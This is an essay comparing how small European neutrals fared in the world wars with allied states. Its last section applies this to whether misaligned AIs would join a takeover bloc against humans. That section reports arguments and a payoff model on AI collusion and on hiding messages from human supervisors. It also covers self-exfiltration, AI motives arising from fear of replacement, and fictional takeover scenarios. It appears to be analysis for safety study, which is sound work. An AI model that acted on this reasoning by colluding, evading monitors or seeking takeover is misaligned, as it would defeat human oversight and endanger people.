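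**Geography.** Location matters a great deal in all three pairs, but it cannot by itself explain why the Netherlands was spared in the first war and invaded in the second, because the country was in the same place in both. The value of that location depended on aircraft range and on where the belligerents meant to fight. In his VoxEU column, Golson says that large bodies of water protected Ireland and Turkey. That is persuasive for Ireland, but Turkey had a land border in Europe, and the sea did not protect Norway.

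**Economic usefulness.** Norway's invasion in 1940 is hard to explain in these terms. German ore ships were already using its neutral waters safely, and Germany gave up that protection to secure the same route by force. The economist Mancur Olson also argued that belligerents can find substitutes for almost any particular good. If he was right, T was always small. Golson replies that substitutes were often more expensive or worse. Ball bearings made from British steel, for instance, failed more often and grounded aircraft. This reply is convincing for bearings, but it shows only that losing a neutral's goods would have hurt, not that the loss would have stopped an invasion.

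Concessions to Germany do not clearly explain which neutrals it spared. In the First World War, Norway increasingly conceded to Britain, Germany's main enemy at sea, and Germany still did not invade. Luxembourg let German troops in without fighting, and Germany occupied it for four years. Concessions look more effective in the Second World War, but Germany did not attack when Sweden stopped letting German soldiers on leave cross the country by train in 1943. By then Germany had few troops to spare, which made an invasion less worthwhile. That explains its restraint at least as well as Sweden's continued trade does.

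*How coherent a group were the European neutrals*, a student thesis by Worley, attributes the survival of neutrals in 1939–1945 to a mixture of diplomatic skill, good fortune and factors they could not control. Switzerland in 1940 fits this well, because Germany used its army elsewhere. Luck is a poor explanation for why the Netherlands was spared in 1914, because Moltke had decided to go round it about six years earlier, for reasons that he could state and that still held when war came.

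None of these factors explains the pattern alone, but location and timing explain the most because together they determined whether Germany wanted the territory at that point in the war. A neutral's own choices about its army, trade and concessions mattered mainly when Germany's interest was moderate.

### What Kruizinga and Golson conclude

The inequality leaves out opinion within the neutral country. Kruizinga argues that neutrality in the First World War survived only where both the belligerents and the neutral's own population thought it better than fighting. Spain, for example, stayed neutral because that was the least divisive option at home. A country could therefore lose its neutrality even if no invader wanted its land, as Italy did in 1915. In all five of the countries studied here, the governments and most of their people wanted to stay out, so whether they could do so depended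 mostly on the belligerents.

He also points out that belligerents often wanted contradictory things from the same neutral. They usually held back because the neutral was economically valuable or because they feared pushing it into joining the enemy, and skilled diplomats could exploit both motives. That fear is part of C, and it helped Norway in 1917.

Golson argues that neutrals in the Second World War made up for their military weakness by offering trade, labour and capital, and that they adjusted these concessions as the balance of power shifted. Swedish exports to Germany peaked in 1941, at the height of German power, and the three neutrals he studied in detail, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, all became more responsive to the Allies after late 1943. The concessions could be very large. By 1945 Germany owed Switzerland nearly 10.7 per cent of Swiss GDP, and Britain owed Portugal 28.6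 per cent of Portuguese GDP.

Some neutrals promised Germany concessions that they mostly didn't deliver. Spain offered 100,000 workers, but never had as many as 10,000 in Germany at one time. Just before the war, the Swiss government agreed to let workers cross the German border more freely. But local officials then enforced permit rules and raised fees, and Golson estimates that the number of Swiss residents working in Germany fell from 1,759 at the end of 1939 to 658 at the end of 1944. He thinks the promises themselves helped to dissuade Germany from invading.

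This evidence is good on how the neutrals behaved, and makes it hard to see Sweden or Switzerland as simply pro-German. It is weaker on why they survived. Golson's three detailed studies all cover survivors, so they cannot show that concessions distinguished these countries from the ones Germany invaded. He calls the survivors clear cases in which concessions outweighed the gain from invasion, but he infers this largely from the fact that they were not invaded. He says Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway offered Germany only limited concessions before it attacked them. But he also thinks the strategic gain was so great that they probably could not have offered enough, which again makes M the deciding term.

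He is more cautious in his own summary in the VoxEU column, where he says that neutrals had to combine military defence with economic usefulness and that "no simple formula" protects a country from outside pressure.

### Machiavelli's warning

In *The Prince*, written in the early sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli argued that staying neutral when two powerful neighbours go to war is a mistake, whoever wins. If the winner will be strong enough to threaten you, neutrality leaves you at its mercy, because a conqueror "does not want doubtful friends" and the loser will not shelter someone who refused to fight for him. If you join a side, a victorious ally owes you something, and a defeated one may still help you. He still advises joining if neither neighbour is dangerous, since the winner will then depend on you.

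Machiavelli might well have been right about Switzerland and Sweden if Germany had won. Hitler shared the contempt for neutrals that Machiavelli expected of a conqueror, and Wylie quotes Hitler as saying that "neutrals or luke-warms" do not make history. Nickels thinks that a victorious Germany would probably have absorbed Switzerland eventually, and that Hitler had long-term designs on Sweden too.

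The victors treated the neutrals much better than he predicted. After the First World War, Denmark gained northern Schleswig from Germany by plebiscite, although it had not fought. Norway won recognition of its sovereignty over the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen, and the League of Nations chose Geneva, in neutral Switzerland, as its seat. Belgium, which had fought on the winning side, asked for Dutch territory at the peace conference but did not get it.

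The Second World War left more resentment of neutrals. Switzerland had to hand over gold and spent months on Allied blacklists after the fighting ended. In 1956 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called neutrality "immoral and shortsighted" except in very unusual circumstances. Yet neither Sweden nor Switzerland lost territory or independence, and Sweden received American recovery aid. Golson reports that after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Swiss town of Schaffhausen in 1944, the United States paid Switzerland $4 million, partly to protect Allied intelligence work in the country. He also quotes Winston Churchill's judgement that "of all the neutrals, Switzerland had the greatest right to distinction".

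The most expensive settlement came half a century later. Holocaust survivors and victims' heirs sued Swiss banks in the United States in 1996, and the banks settled for about $1.25 billion.

Machiavelli's advice is also incomplete for small states. He warns princes not to join a stronger power in attacking others unless they have no choice, because victory will leave them at its mercy. But any ally strong enough to protect the five countries would have been far stronger than they were. His warning about neutrality seems right if the winner is predatory, but too pessimistic if the winner wants trade and a stable peace. A small state usually has to choose before it knows which kind of power will win.

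### How much ten cases can show

Counting six successes and four failures exaggerates how much evidence there is, because the ten outcomes are not independent. The four invasions came from three German decisions: the war plan of 1914, the attack on Norway, and the western offensive of May 1940. Some neutrals were also safer because Germany had attacked others. The march through Belgium reduced any need to go through Switzerland, and the occupation of Norway cut Sweden off from the Allies.

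The evidence is also limited because Germany took part in all of these invasions, so the pattern may reflect German strategy more than the behavior of great powers in general. Britain did occupy neutral Iceland in May 1940 for its position in the Atlantic, with almost no military losses. That fits the inequality, but one more case is not enough to show that the pattern holds for other great powers.

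Motives are also hard to recover. German leaders often spoke to persuade, and Hitler's stated reasons changed with his audience. Golson tries to avoid this problem by inferring preferences from trade, on the principle that governments' actions reveal more than their words. He acknowledges that trade figures cannot show what other pressure the belligerents applied. Some motives fit none of the four terms. Nickels argues that Hitler wanted to destroy Czechoslovakia as an end in itself and might even have preferred a battle to a peaceful takeover, so an offer of arms or a threat to blow up factories would probably have made no difference.

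Survival can look more planned in hindsight than it was. Golson cites work on wartime bond prices by the economists Bruno Frey and Marcel Kucher, which suggests that investors saw little risk of a German invasion of Switzerland after June 1940. He takes this as a sign that Swiss concessions were working. But that summer, German officers were drafting Operation Tannenbaum, a plan to invade Switzerland. The investors were right about the outcome, though they could hardly have known how far the planning had gone or that Hitler would attack the Soviet Union.

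## Whether sitting out is common, and whether allies fared better

All five countries chose neutrality, so their history cannot show how common that choice is among threatened states, or whether they would have fared better with an ally. Answering either question requires a comparison with states that chose differently.

### Three centuries of hiding

Paul Schroeder's survey *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994) challenged Kenneth Waltz's theory that states, taken together, tend to balance against the strongest power. Schroeder found that they rarely did. Threatened states often hid or joined the stronger side instead. Others tried what he called "transcending", appealing to law or shared institutions to remove the danger for everyone.

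Elman and colleagues go through many of his examples. Most states did not balance against France between 1600 and 1713, because they knew they could not fight a great power on equal terms. The Dutch once negotiated with France for part of the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium. After Peter the Great defeated the Swedish army, smaller powers joined Russia mainly to get a share of Sweden's empire. During a crisis between Austria and Prussia in 1785, some of the smallest German states appealed to law and tried to form a union. In the 1930s, states facing Germany variously appeased it, joined it, hid or declared neutrality. Some that had joined it changed sides as the war turned against Germany.

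Colin and Miriam Elman accept Schroeder's main finding and call it important. They agree that it is a problem for Waltz, who expected balancing to be the general tendency, though he allowed for buck-passing when there are several great powers. But they argue that it does not undermine realism more broadly, because in most of Schroeder's cases states still responded to external threats with policies that suited their strength. They concede that domestic politics clearly guided England's entry into the Nine Years War against France (1688–97).

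Schroeder replied that a theory compatible with every possible policy explains nothing. His argument is stronger on prediction, since a theory that counts hiding, joining and resisting all as rational self-help cannot predict which one a given state will choose. The Elmans' point that hiding is typical of the weakest states does give a usable prediction, and Schroeder's cases fit it. But Schroeder chose his cases as a historian and did not count them, so his survey shows that hiding was common but not how often states hid.

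### Who joins a war under way

Most states stay out of most wars because the fighting is far away. When Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, no third country sent forces into the battle.

In *When and Whom to Join*, Joyce, Ghosn and Bayer (2013) studied third parties to disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from military threats to full-scale wars. Their main analysis counted only major powers and neighbours of a disputant as potential joiners. This excluded about 60 per cent of the possible combinations of two disputants and a third state, but only 54 cases of actual joining. Small, distant states almost never join, and including them makes staying out look like a decision more often than it is. The five neutrals all bordered Germany or were a short voyage away, so they belonged to the group that does most of the joining.

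Trade can also keep a state out. *Choosing Sides* (Aydin, 2008) examined disputes from 1870 to 2001 and found that states with important trade ties to one disputant were more likely to join on that side, while states with important ties to both tended to join neither. The five countries fit this pattern, since all traded heavily with both Germany and its enemies. But most disputes in such a sample were much smaller than a world war, so the pattern only modestly supports trade as the reason the five countries stayed out.

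The likely consequences of defeat matter too. Bollt's *Innocent Blood*, a review of research on small neutrals, summarises Stacy Bergstrom Haldi's argument that great powers widened wars more often in the eighteenth century because defeat did them less harm. Later wars required far more from a country and could destroy its government, so outsiders had more reason to hesitate before joining.

The world wars still drew in most of Europe. On the fuller counts of fifteen neutrals in 1914 and twenty-two in 1939, they ended up as follows:

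| Outcome | First war | Second war |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | 6 | 5 |
| Another state attacked, occupied or annexed them first | 3 | 12 |
| Took a side | 6 | 5 |

In the First World War, Italy, Romania, Portugal and Greece eventually sided with the Allies, and Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire with Germany. Some had little choice. Greece, for example, entered fully only after the Allies had blockaded it and forced out its king.

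In the second war, Italy, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria joined Germany while it was winning, and Turkey declared war on Germany when Germany had nearly lost. The twelve in the middle row include Finland, which fought beside Germany from 1941 after the Soviet Union had attacked it, and Iceland, which Britain occupied. None of the twenty-two states joined the Allies while Germany was ahead unless they had been attacked first. This strongly supports Schroeder's view of how weak states behave, at least in that war. Nearly every small state in Europe tried to sit out, and those that chose to enter the war mostly joined the side that looked likely to win.

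### Four states with promises of help

Some small states had alliances with great powers that did not protect them. Czechoslovakia had been allied with France since the 1920s, and from 1935 it had a treaty with the Soviet Union that applied only if France acted first. It also had a modern army and strong border fortifications. At Munich in September 1938, France and Britain agreed with Germany and Italy that Czechoslovakia must give up its German-speaking borderlands, where most of those fortifications stood. Germany occupied Prague in March 1939 without a fight.

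Poland was allied with France from 1921 and had a British guarantee from 31 March 1939. Both countries declared war two days after Germany invaded Poland, but neither seriously attacked Germany in the west, and the Soviet Union invaded Poland from the east on 17 September. Organised Polish resistance ended in early October. The war killed between five and six million Polish citizens, about three million of them Jews, and left the country under Soviet control.

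In April 1939, Britain and France also guaranteed Greece and Romania. Greece drove back an Italian invasion in the autumn of 1940. Germany attacked in April 1941, and the roughly 60,000 British, Australian and New Zealand troops sent to help Greece could not stop the Germans. Perhaps 300,000 Greeks died of hunger under the occupation. Greece finished on the winning side and gained the Dodecanese islands from Italy.

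Romania got no help. In the summer of 1940, after France's defeat, it lost about a third of its territory to the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria. It renounced the British guarantee, joined Germany and sent its army into the Soviet Union, then changed sides in 1944.

Joining a side could bring larger gains than neutrality, as well as larger losses. Romania joined the Allies in 1916 in return for a promise of Transylvania, and within months the Central Powers held Bucharest. But after the war Romania more than doubled its territory, and no state that had stayed neutral gained anything comparable.

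### Why the raw comparison misleads

All four of these states lost territory or independence, while Germany invaded three of the five neutrals in the same war. But Britain guaranteed Poland and Greece because they were already in danger, so this comparison doesn't show that allies make a small state less safe. Britain guaranteed Poland two weeks after Germany took Prague, because it thought Poland might be next. It guaranteed Greece six days after Italy invaded neighbouring Albania.

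A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose an alliance cuts a state's chance of invasion by a quarter. If the states that seek allies would otherwise face an 80 per cent chance, their risk falls to 60 per cent. If the states that stay neutral are in safer places and face a 30 per cent chance, allied states will still be invaded twice as often as neutral ones, even though every alliance lowered the risk.

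Attackers create a second bias. A government planning an invasion will prefer victims whose allies it expects to stay at home, so the alliances tested in war are disproportionately weak. Alliances that deter an attack leave no war to count. This may be why Alastair Smith, whose 1996 study Aydin cites, found that an ally was only 25 per cent more likely than a non-ally to join a war. Other researchers Aydin cites found allies more reliable once they checked what each treaty promised. By that standard, France and Britain kept their word to Poland by declaring war, although this did little to help Poland.

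Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all lay between Germany and the Soviet Union. Poland had great-power allies and the three Baltic states were neutral, but all four lost their independence between September 1939 and August 1940. In the Balkans, Germany attacked Greece and Yugoslavia on the same morning, although only Greece had a British guarantee. Neither alliances nor neutrality protected these states, though Poland suffered far worse than its neutral neighbours in the first months.

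### Buffer states

A much larger sample points the same way. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) asked why states lose their independence, focusing on buffer states, which lie between two rivals. She argues that each rival fears the other will conquer the buffer and gain an advantage. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to move first, even if both would rather the buffer survived. Britain and Germany were in much the same position over Norway in 1940.

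Fazal estimated each state's risk of dying over time, accounting for its power and alliances. Buffer states were significantly more likely to die than others, while power was only weakly related to survival. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, an anonymous set of study notes on the article, gives second-hand figures. Of 202 states since 1816, 50 died, 35 of them by violence. A buffer state's risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states. Alliances made no measurable difference, even among buffers.

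That last result may mean that alliances do nothing for survival, or that they help but mostly endangered states have them, so the benefit and the extra danger cancel out. Fazal's control for buffer status reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because governments know things about their neighbours' intentions that no dataset records.

The finding that buffer states die more often than other states is firmer. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a book chapter, reports a new test that strongly supports it. The chapter finds no evidence that territorial disputes both make states buffers and cause their deaths. Buffers die more often partly because they lose wars more often than other states.

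Buffer states are in danger, but it is unclear whether choosing an ally makes them safer. Bollt, drawing on Palo's work on Belgium, makes a case for staying neutral. A buffer that picks an ally may pick the loser, as informed observers often do. If it stays neutral, it either avoids the war or is invaded by one side and gains the other as an ally. This describes Belgium in 1914 well, but it leaves out the harm of having no joint plan with that ally, which Belgium suffered in 1940, and the chance that a firm alliance would have prevented the attack.

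Fazal also found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. This makes the good record of NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949, hard to interpret. No member has lost its independence, but neither have Sweden, Switzerland, Austria or Ireland, which spent the Cold War outside it.

Conquest has become rarer, but buffer states can still be in danger. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Tanisha Fazal*, 2014), Fazal described Ukraine as a buffer between NATO and Russia, which had just seized Crimea. Ukraine was non-aligned by law at the time. She guessed that an attempt to take the whole country would bring a much stronger Western response. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Western governments sent Ukraine weapons and imposed heavy sanctions on Russia but did not enter the war.

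### What small states chose afterwards

Governments had their own views on whether neutrality had worked. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, tested whether small powers' experience in a world war explains what they did in the peace that followed. His idea, taken from psychology and research on organisations, is that people draw simple lessons from dramatic events and stick to them, repeating policies that worked and dropping those that failed.

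Reiter recorded whether each small power preferred neutrality or an alliance with a great power, counting those that wanted an ally but could not find one as preferring alliance. He counted neutrality as a failure if the state was invaded. He judged alliances by comparing the population a state lost in the war with what it gained in the settlement, a measure he admits is crude. He then compared these experiences with the level of outside threat, measured partly by military spending.

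Wartime experience was a very powerful predictor of peacetime choices. Threat had only marginal effects, and more threatened states may even have been less inclined to seek allies. The other variables in the full model improved its fit just enough to pass the usual statistical test.

The five countries fit his thesis perfectly if one looks at the first settled choice each made after a war:

| Country | First war, then policy | Second war, then policy |
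|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Invaded, then French accord | Invaded, then NATO |
| Netherlands | Spared, then neutral | Invaded, then NATO |
| Norway | Spared, then neutral | Invaded, then NATO |
| Sweden | Spared, then neutral | Spared, then neutral |
| Switzerland | Spared, then neutral | Spared, then neutral |

Reiter's book *Crucible of Beliefs* mainly tries to explain the cases in the right-hand column, along with Ireland, which also stayed out of both the war and NATO. It goes further than the article by arguing that leaders ignore the level of threat and focus on avoiding past mistakes and repeating past successes.

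That seems too strong. In 1940 Germany invaded the countries whose territory mattered most in a war for western Europe and the Atlantic, and that territory still mattered in 1949. Norway might have joined NATO because it had been invaded, or because it had a long Atlantic coast and a border with the Soviet Union. In 1948 Sweden proposed a Scandinavian defence union independent of both blocs, but the talks failed because Norway wanted a link to the Western powers. The two neighbours were worried about the same country and reached different conclusions, as Reiter would expect, but their geography also differed.

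Threat also helps explain when Norway sought an alliance. In the first years after the German occupation, Norway tried to stay on good terms with both East and West. It changed course in 1948, after Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union pressed Finland into a treaty.

Portugal and Turkey are hard to reconcile with Reiter's thesis. Both had kept out of the fighting, but Portugal was a founding member of NATO and Turkey joined in 1952 after Soviet demands for bases on its straits. However, both had treaties with Britain during the war, so joining NATO could be seen as repeating a successful alliance. Belgium's return to neutrality in 1936 is harder to reconcile. Reiter counts it as a failure for his theory and attributes it mainly to domestic politics.

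Reiter's argument also fails to explain Sweden's decision to join NATO. Sweden applied in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and became a member in March 2024. Nothing in its own experience had discredited neutrality, which had kept it out of war for more than two centuries. Reiter's evidence is about lessons that states learn first-hand, so it doesn't show that Swedes would learn from Ukraine's experience. The simpler explanation is that Russia had become more frightening. Switzerland, whose neutrality had been equally successful, adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia after the invasion but did not apply to NATO. It is surrounded by NATO members, neutral Austria and tiny Liechtenstein.

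## Would misaligned AIs join a bloc against humans or sit out?

Most of Europe's small states tried to stay out of the world wars, and many entered only when attacked. Misaligned AIs might face a similar choice if several developers built systems of comparable strength and some of those systems formed a bloc against humans. An AI outside the bloc could join it, help humans against it, or sit out. Nobody has seen AIs make this choice, so the debate consists of arguments about incentives, plus a few fictional scenarios and role-playing games.

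The question often comes up in discussions of a proposal to improve safety by playing misaligned AIs off against each other, for instance by making each one supervise the others. This might work because AIs that are misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too.

### The case for joining

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that this proposal would fail because AIs could negotiate with each other faster and better than with humans. Ruthenis was writing about superintelligent AIs, meaning ones far more capable than people, and described three ways they might conspire under human supervision. First, the best methods of reasoning may be much the same for any mind, so very capable AIs might come to think alike, which would let them predict each other's actions and coordinate without communicating. Second, they might learn to read each other's code well enough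 to verify each other's goals, and then build a successor that served all of those goals. Third, they could hide messages from their human supervisors in ordinary text.

Ruthenis did not think the argument needed any of these. Powerful groups that hate each other often combine against a weaker one, and Ruthenis thought this was because they talk to each other so much. In the post's main example, two rival industrial nations arrive in a pre-industrial tribe's territory. A clever member of the tribe makes one nation a good offer to help trap the other. But the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and hints of the offer leak out in those meetings. The second nation then makes the first a better offer, and they end up sharing the territory.

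*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, July 2025) reposts a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Buterin was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which misaligned American and Chinese AIs make a deal and humanity dies out. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden wrote that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Abram Demski doubted that having more AI companies would help, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. If similar training produced similar goals, each AI would also have less to fear from the others' success.

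### Informers, human offers and rival empires

Tom Davidson asked in the same thread why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI that sided with the humans could inform on all the others. Humans can make offers openly and bind themselves through courts and contracts. An AI planning to break the law and deceive humans gives other AIs reason to doubt its promises. Davidson compared this to revolutions, in which the winners often turn on each other.

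Another commenter, GideonF, imagined three misaligned AIs. One of them might offer to use humanity's resources to defeat the other two, in exchange for 80 per cent of everything humanity could ever control. That share would be worth more to it than a three-way split with the other AIs.

Ruthenis replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once humans stopped being useful to it. Ruthenis added that asking it for tools to check its honesty would not help, because it could build flaws into them. Finnveden agreed that a bloc was not certain, but thought humans were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of future resources. He thought AIs that conspired together might be able to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they did not have to rely on promises. Finnveden also expected that,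 if very capable AIs accused each other, humans would probably be unable to tell which to believe. Davidson thought some evidence would be clear enough, such as an AI being caught trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

The point about informers seems strong for AIs that humans can still check, because a single informer can expose a conspiracy. Ruthenis's reply gets stronger as the gap in ability grows, so the writers may disagree partly because they have different stages of AI development in mind.

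Readers had already challenged the colonial comparison in 2023. One pointed out that colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other, and that how Native American peoples fared depended partly on which power they sided with. Ruthenis asked how often playing both sides had left the colonised better off. History gives each of them some support. The Iroquois stayed mostly neutral between Britain and France for decades after 1701 and won gifts and concessions from both, but they lost much of that leverage when Britain drove France out of North America. Humans are the weaker party in this comparison, so rivalry between AIs could protect them for as long as it lasts.

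Another reader thought the design of ordinary software would prevent collusion. An AI that handles each request separately, with no memory of earlier ones, may not be able to tell who is asking or whether anyone is watching, and it has little opportunity to plot. This protection weakens as developers give AIs memory and tasks that last for days.

### The risk of trying

An AI might refuse to join simply because the attempt could fail. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, it must have goals that power would help it achieve, and its incentives must favour trying. Those incentives depend on the chance of success, what the AI would gain, how bad failure would be for it, how well it could do without a takeover, and whether it objects to the methods a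 takeover would require.

Carlsmith argues that the usual case for AI risk assumes an AI so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed in taking over. The consequences of failure then hardly matter, and even a small gain is enough reason to try. If success is far from certain, an AI has to weigh all five factors. But AIs that would fail alone can improve their odds by forming a bloc, and Carlsmith is less optimistic about preventing a takeover by a group of AIs with different goals than by a single AI.

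An AI weaker than the rest of the world combined could also pursue its goals by trading, seeking legal rights or arguing openly for what it wants. If AIs became much more productive than people, they could grow rich lawfully, and they might value property law as protection against each other. But trade requires both sides to have something to offer. If human labour became nearly worthless, humans would have little to bargain with except their property, and AIs strong enough to change the law might stop respecting human ownership.

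How much the risk matters also depends on the AI's attitude to gambles. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, compares two AIs that each have a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. The first is risk-neutral, meaning it values twice the resources twice as much, so humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling.

The second AI is risk-averse, and each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. Its utility from wealth *w*, in dollars, is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which never exceeds 1. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is enough. The sum is so small because the AI thinks payment is slightly more likely than a successful rebellion, and it barely values money beyond a few hundred dollars. If it thought a successful rebellion was more likely than payment,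 no offer would be enough. These numbers describe an AI with the preferences the paper proposes training for, and nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have them.

### Goldstein's bargaining account

The alternatives to rebellion are worth more to an AI if humans and AIs can reach a lasting settlement. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines whether they could, using the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model, which treats war as a lottery that destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. Suppose two sides are competing for resources worth 1, war would destroy a fifth of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4. Such a split always exists in this model because war leaves less to divide than peace does.

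Wars still happen, and Goldstein discusses three reasons that might apply especially to AIs and humans. One is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. If each thought it had a 70 per cent chance, each would expect 0.56 from war, and no division of 1 could give both that much. Such disagreement is likely because test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and even developers do not fully understand how their systems reach decisions. Humans may also refuse to believe that AIs could win, and both sides would have reason to bluff.

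A second cause is a shift in power. Humans can expect AIs to become stronger, so they cannot trust AIs to stick to terms agreed today. The declining side has a reason to attack early, and the rising side, knowing this, has a reason to strike first. Goldstein mentions the view that Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from growing stronger. Some agreements would themselves shift power, which makes them hard to keep stable. AIs would become weaker if they accepted an off switch and stronger if humans let them improve themselves.

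The third concerns how wars stay limited. Enemies often stop at obvious lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the AIs sparing theirs, and the AIs' data centres may stand inside human cities. In a simple game Goldstein uses, each side does best by matching the other's choice of total war or restraint, so either can last. Without an obvious line to stop at, the two sides may fail to settle on restraint even if both prefer it.

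Goldstein limits the account to AIs with roughly human-level power, since much stronger ones would not need to bargain. The paper mostly treats the AIs as one side, though it suggests ways they might organise, such as voting online, pooling digital money and punishing disobedient members with cyberattacks.

The same obstacles to agreement would arise inside a bloc. Its members could disagree about their chances of winning, and the weaker ones could not be sure that the strongest would share anything afterward. Goldstein's remedies include limits on how fast AIs improve, more trade with them, and more variety in how developers build them, to make it harder for them to act together. The last idea draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate who goes first.

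### What waiting costs

AIs as a group are the rising power in Goldstein's account, but any particular AI is in decline, because its developer will probably replace it with a better model, perhaps within months. Manheim points out in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that AIs that help build stronger systems are building their own replacements. An AI that sits out this year may not be running next year, so waiting is less safe for it than it was for Switzerland.

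This could push an AI towards a gamble while it still has the chance, or towards a deal with humans. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for deals. It considers a misaligned AI with less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. That AI could hope that a later system will take over and either share its goals or reward its help, but it cannot agree terms with a system that does not exist yet. Humans already exist and can negotiate openly. They might give money to a foundation that would act for the AI. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and disclose the signals it uses to collude with other AIs.

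In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, Redwood Research sees human credibility as the main obstacle to deals with misaligned AIs. The AI has no legal standing to sue, and it may forget the negotiation while the humans remember everything it revealed. Redwood therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, without relying on long-term human promises.

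*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, combines most of these pressures. A misaligned American AI called Agent-4 allies with a misaligned Chinese one, Deep-2. Each would probably end up powerless against the United States without the other, and the alliance holds because neither can seize power alone. They gain influence over several countries' weapons but estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent. If they waited to gather more resources, an aligned American AI would overtake them.

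They provoke a crisis and then negotiate. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the aligned AI and its human allies get the remaining quarter and keep the Earth. Since neither side trusts the other, they build a new AI to enforce the terms. The author tried two other endings that did not work, and thinks the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed. Goldstein also gives good reasons to expect a shift in power like the one in this story to lead to war instead of a bargain. The scenario illustrates why AIs with poor odds might settle, but it is not evidence that they would.

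### A model of the choice

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. Let *p* be the bloc's chance of winning without a particular AI, and *d* the amount that AI would add by joining. Joining then pays

(*p* + *d*)·*a* + (1 − *p* − *d*)·*b*

and sitting out pays

*p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*e*

where

- *a* is the AI's payoff if it joins and the bloc wins,
- *b* is its payoff if it joins and the bloc loses,
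- *c* is its payoff if it sits out and the bloc wins,
- *e* is its payoff if it sits out and the bloc loses.

These numbers are illustrative. Let a payoff of 1 mean the AI gets everything it wants, and suppose that joining raises the bloc's chance of winning only slightly, from *p* to *p* + *d*, where *d* = 0.02. A winning member gets 0.10, and a losing member gets 0 because humans shut it down. An AI that sits out gets 0.02 if the bloc wins and 0.05 if humans win. The expected payoff is then 0.10*p* + 0.002 for joining and 0.05 − 0.03*p* for sitting out. Joining is better only if *p* is above 0.048 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.37.

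So this AI would turn down a bloc with a one-in-three chance of success, even though a winning member gets twice as much as it could expect from humans. The threshold moves a good deal if one number changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Joining pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| The AI is a major power (*d* = 0.20) | 0.23 |
| The bloc destroys AIs that sat out (*c* = 0) | 0.32 |
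| The bloc treats them as well as members (*c* = 0.10) | 0.96 |
| Humans will soon replace the AI (*e* = 0.01) | 0.09 |
| Humans reward AIs that stay out (*e* = 0.08) | 0.49 |
| The AI gains little from extra resources (*a* = 0.06) | 0.54 |

Replacement lowers the threshold most, because an AI that expects almost nothing from a human victory will join a bloc even if the bloc is unlikely to win. This supports the argument that waiting is dangerous. The fourth row describes free-riding, where an AI that would share the winnings anyway has almost no reason to take part. When Machiavelli warned against neutrality, he was in effect claiming that *c* is low.

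The AI also has to estimate *p*. A commenter on Manheim's post suggested that the first AIs to attempt a takeover will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances, so an invited AI should probably discount what the bloc's founders tell it about *p*.

Helping humans is the third option. Suppose that informing on the bloc lowers its chance of winning by *h*. Helping then pays

(1 − *p* + *h*)·*f* + (*p* − *h*)·*g*

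where *f* is the helper's payoff if humans win and *g* its payoff if the bloc wins anyway. Let *h* be 0.05, since one informer may do the bloc more harm than one member does it good. Let *g* be 0, because the bloc would punish a traitor, and let *f* be 0.055, slightly more than humans give an AI that sits out. The payoffs are then:

| Bloc's chance (*p*) | Join | Sit out | Help humans |
|---|---|---|---|
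| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| 0.34 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.030 |

Helping humans is the AI's best option when *p* is below 0.31, and joining the bloc is best when *p* is above 0.37. Sitting out is best only in the narrow range between them. If humans raised the reward for helping to 0.07, sitting out would never be best, and the AI would help humans up to a *p* of 0.42 and join the bloc above that. Neutrality is therefore most attractive to an AI when the outcome is in doubt and humans offer little for helping, or when the AI does not believe they will deliver what they offer.

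### When each decision changes the odds

So far the bloc's chance has been fixed, but it would rise as more AIs joined. Suppose the founders have a 0.25 chance on their own and invite eight others, each of which would add 0.02. The payoffs are the original ones, leaving aside the option of helping humans. Each invited AI then faces these choices:

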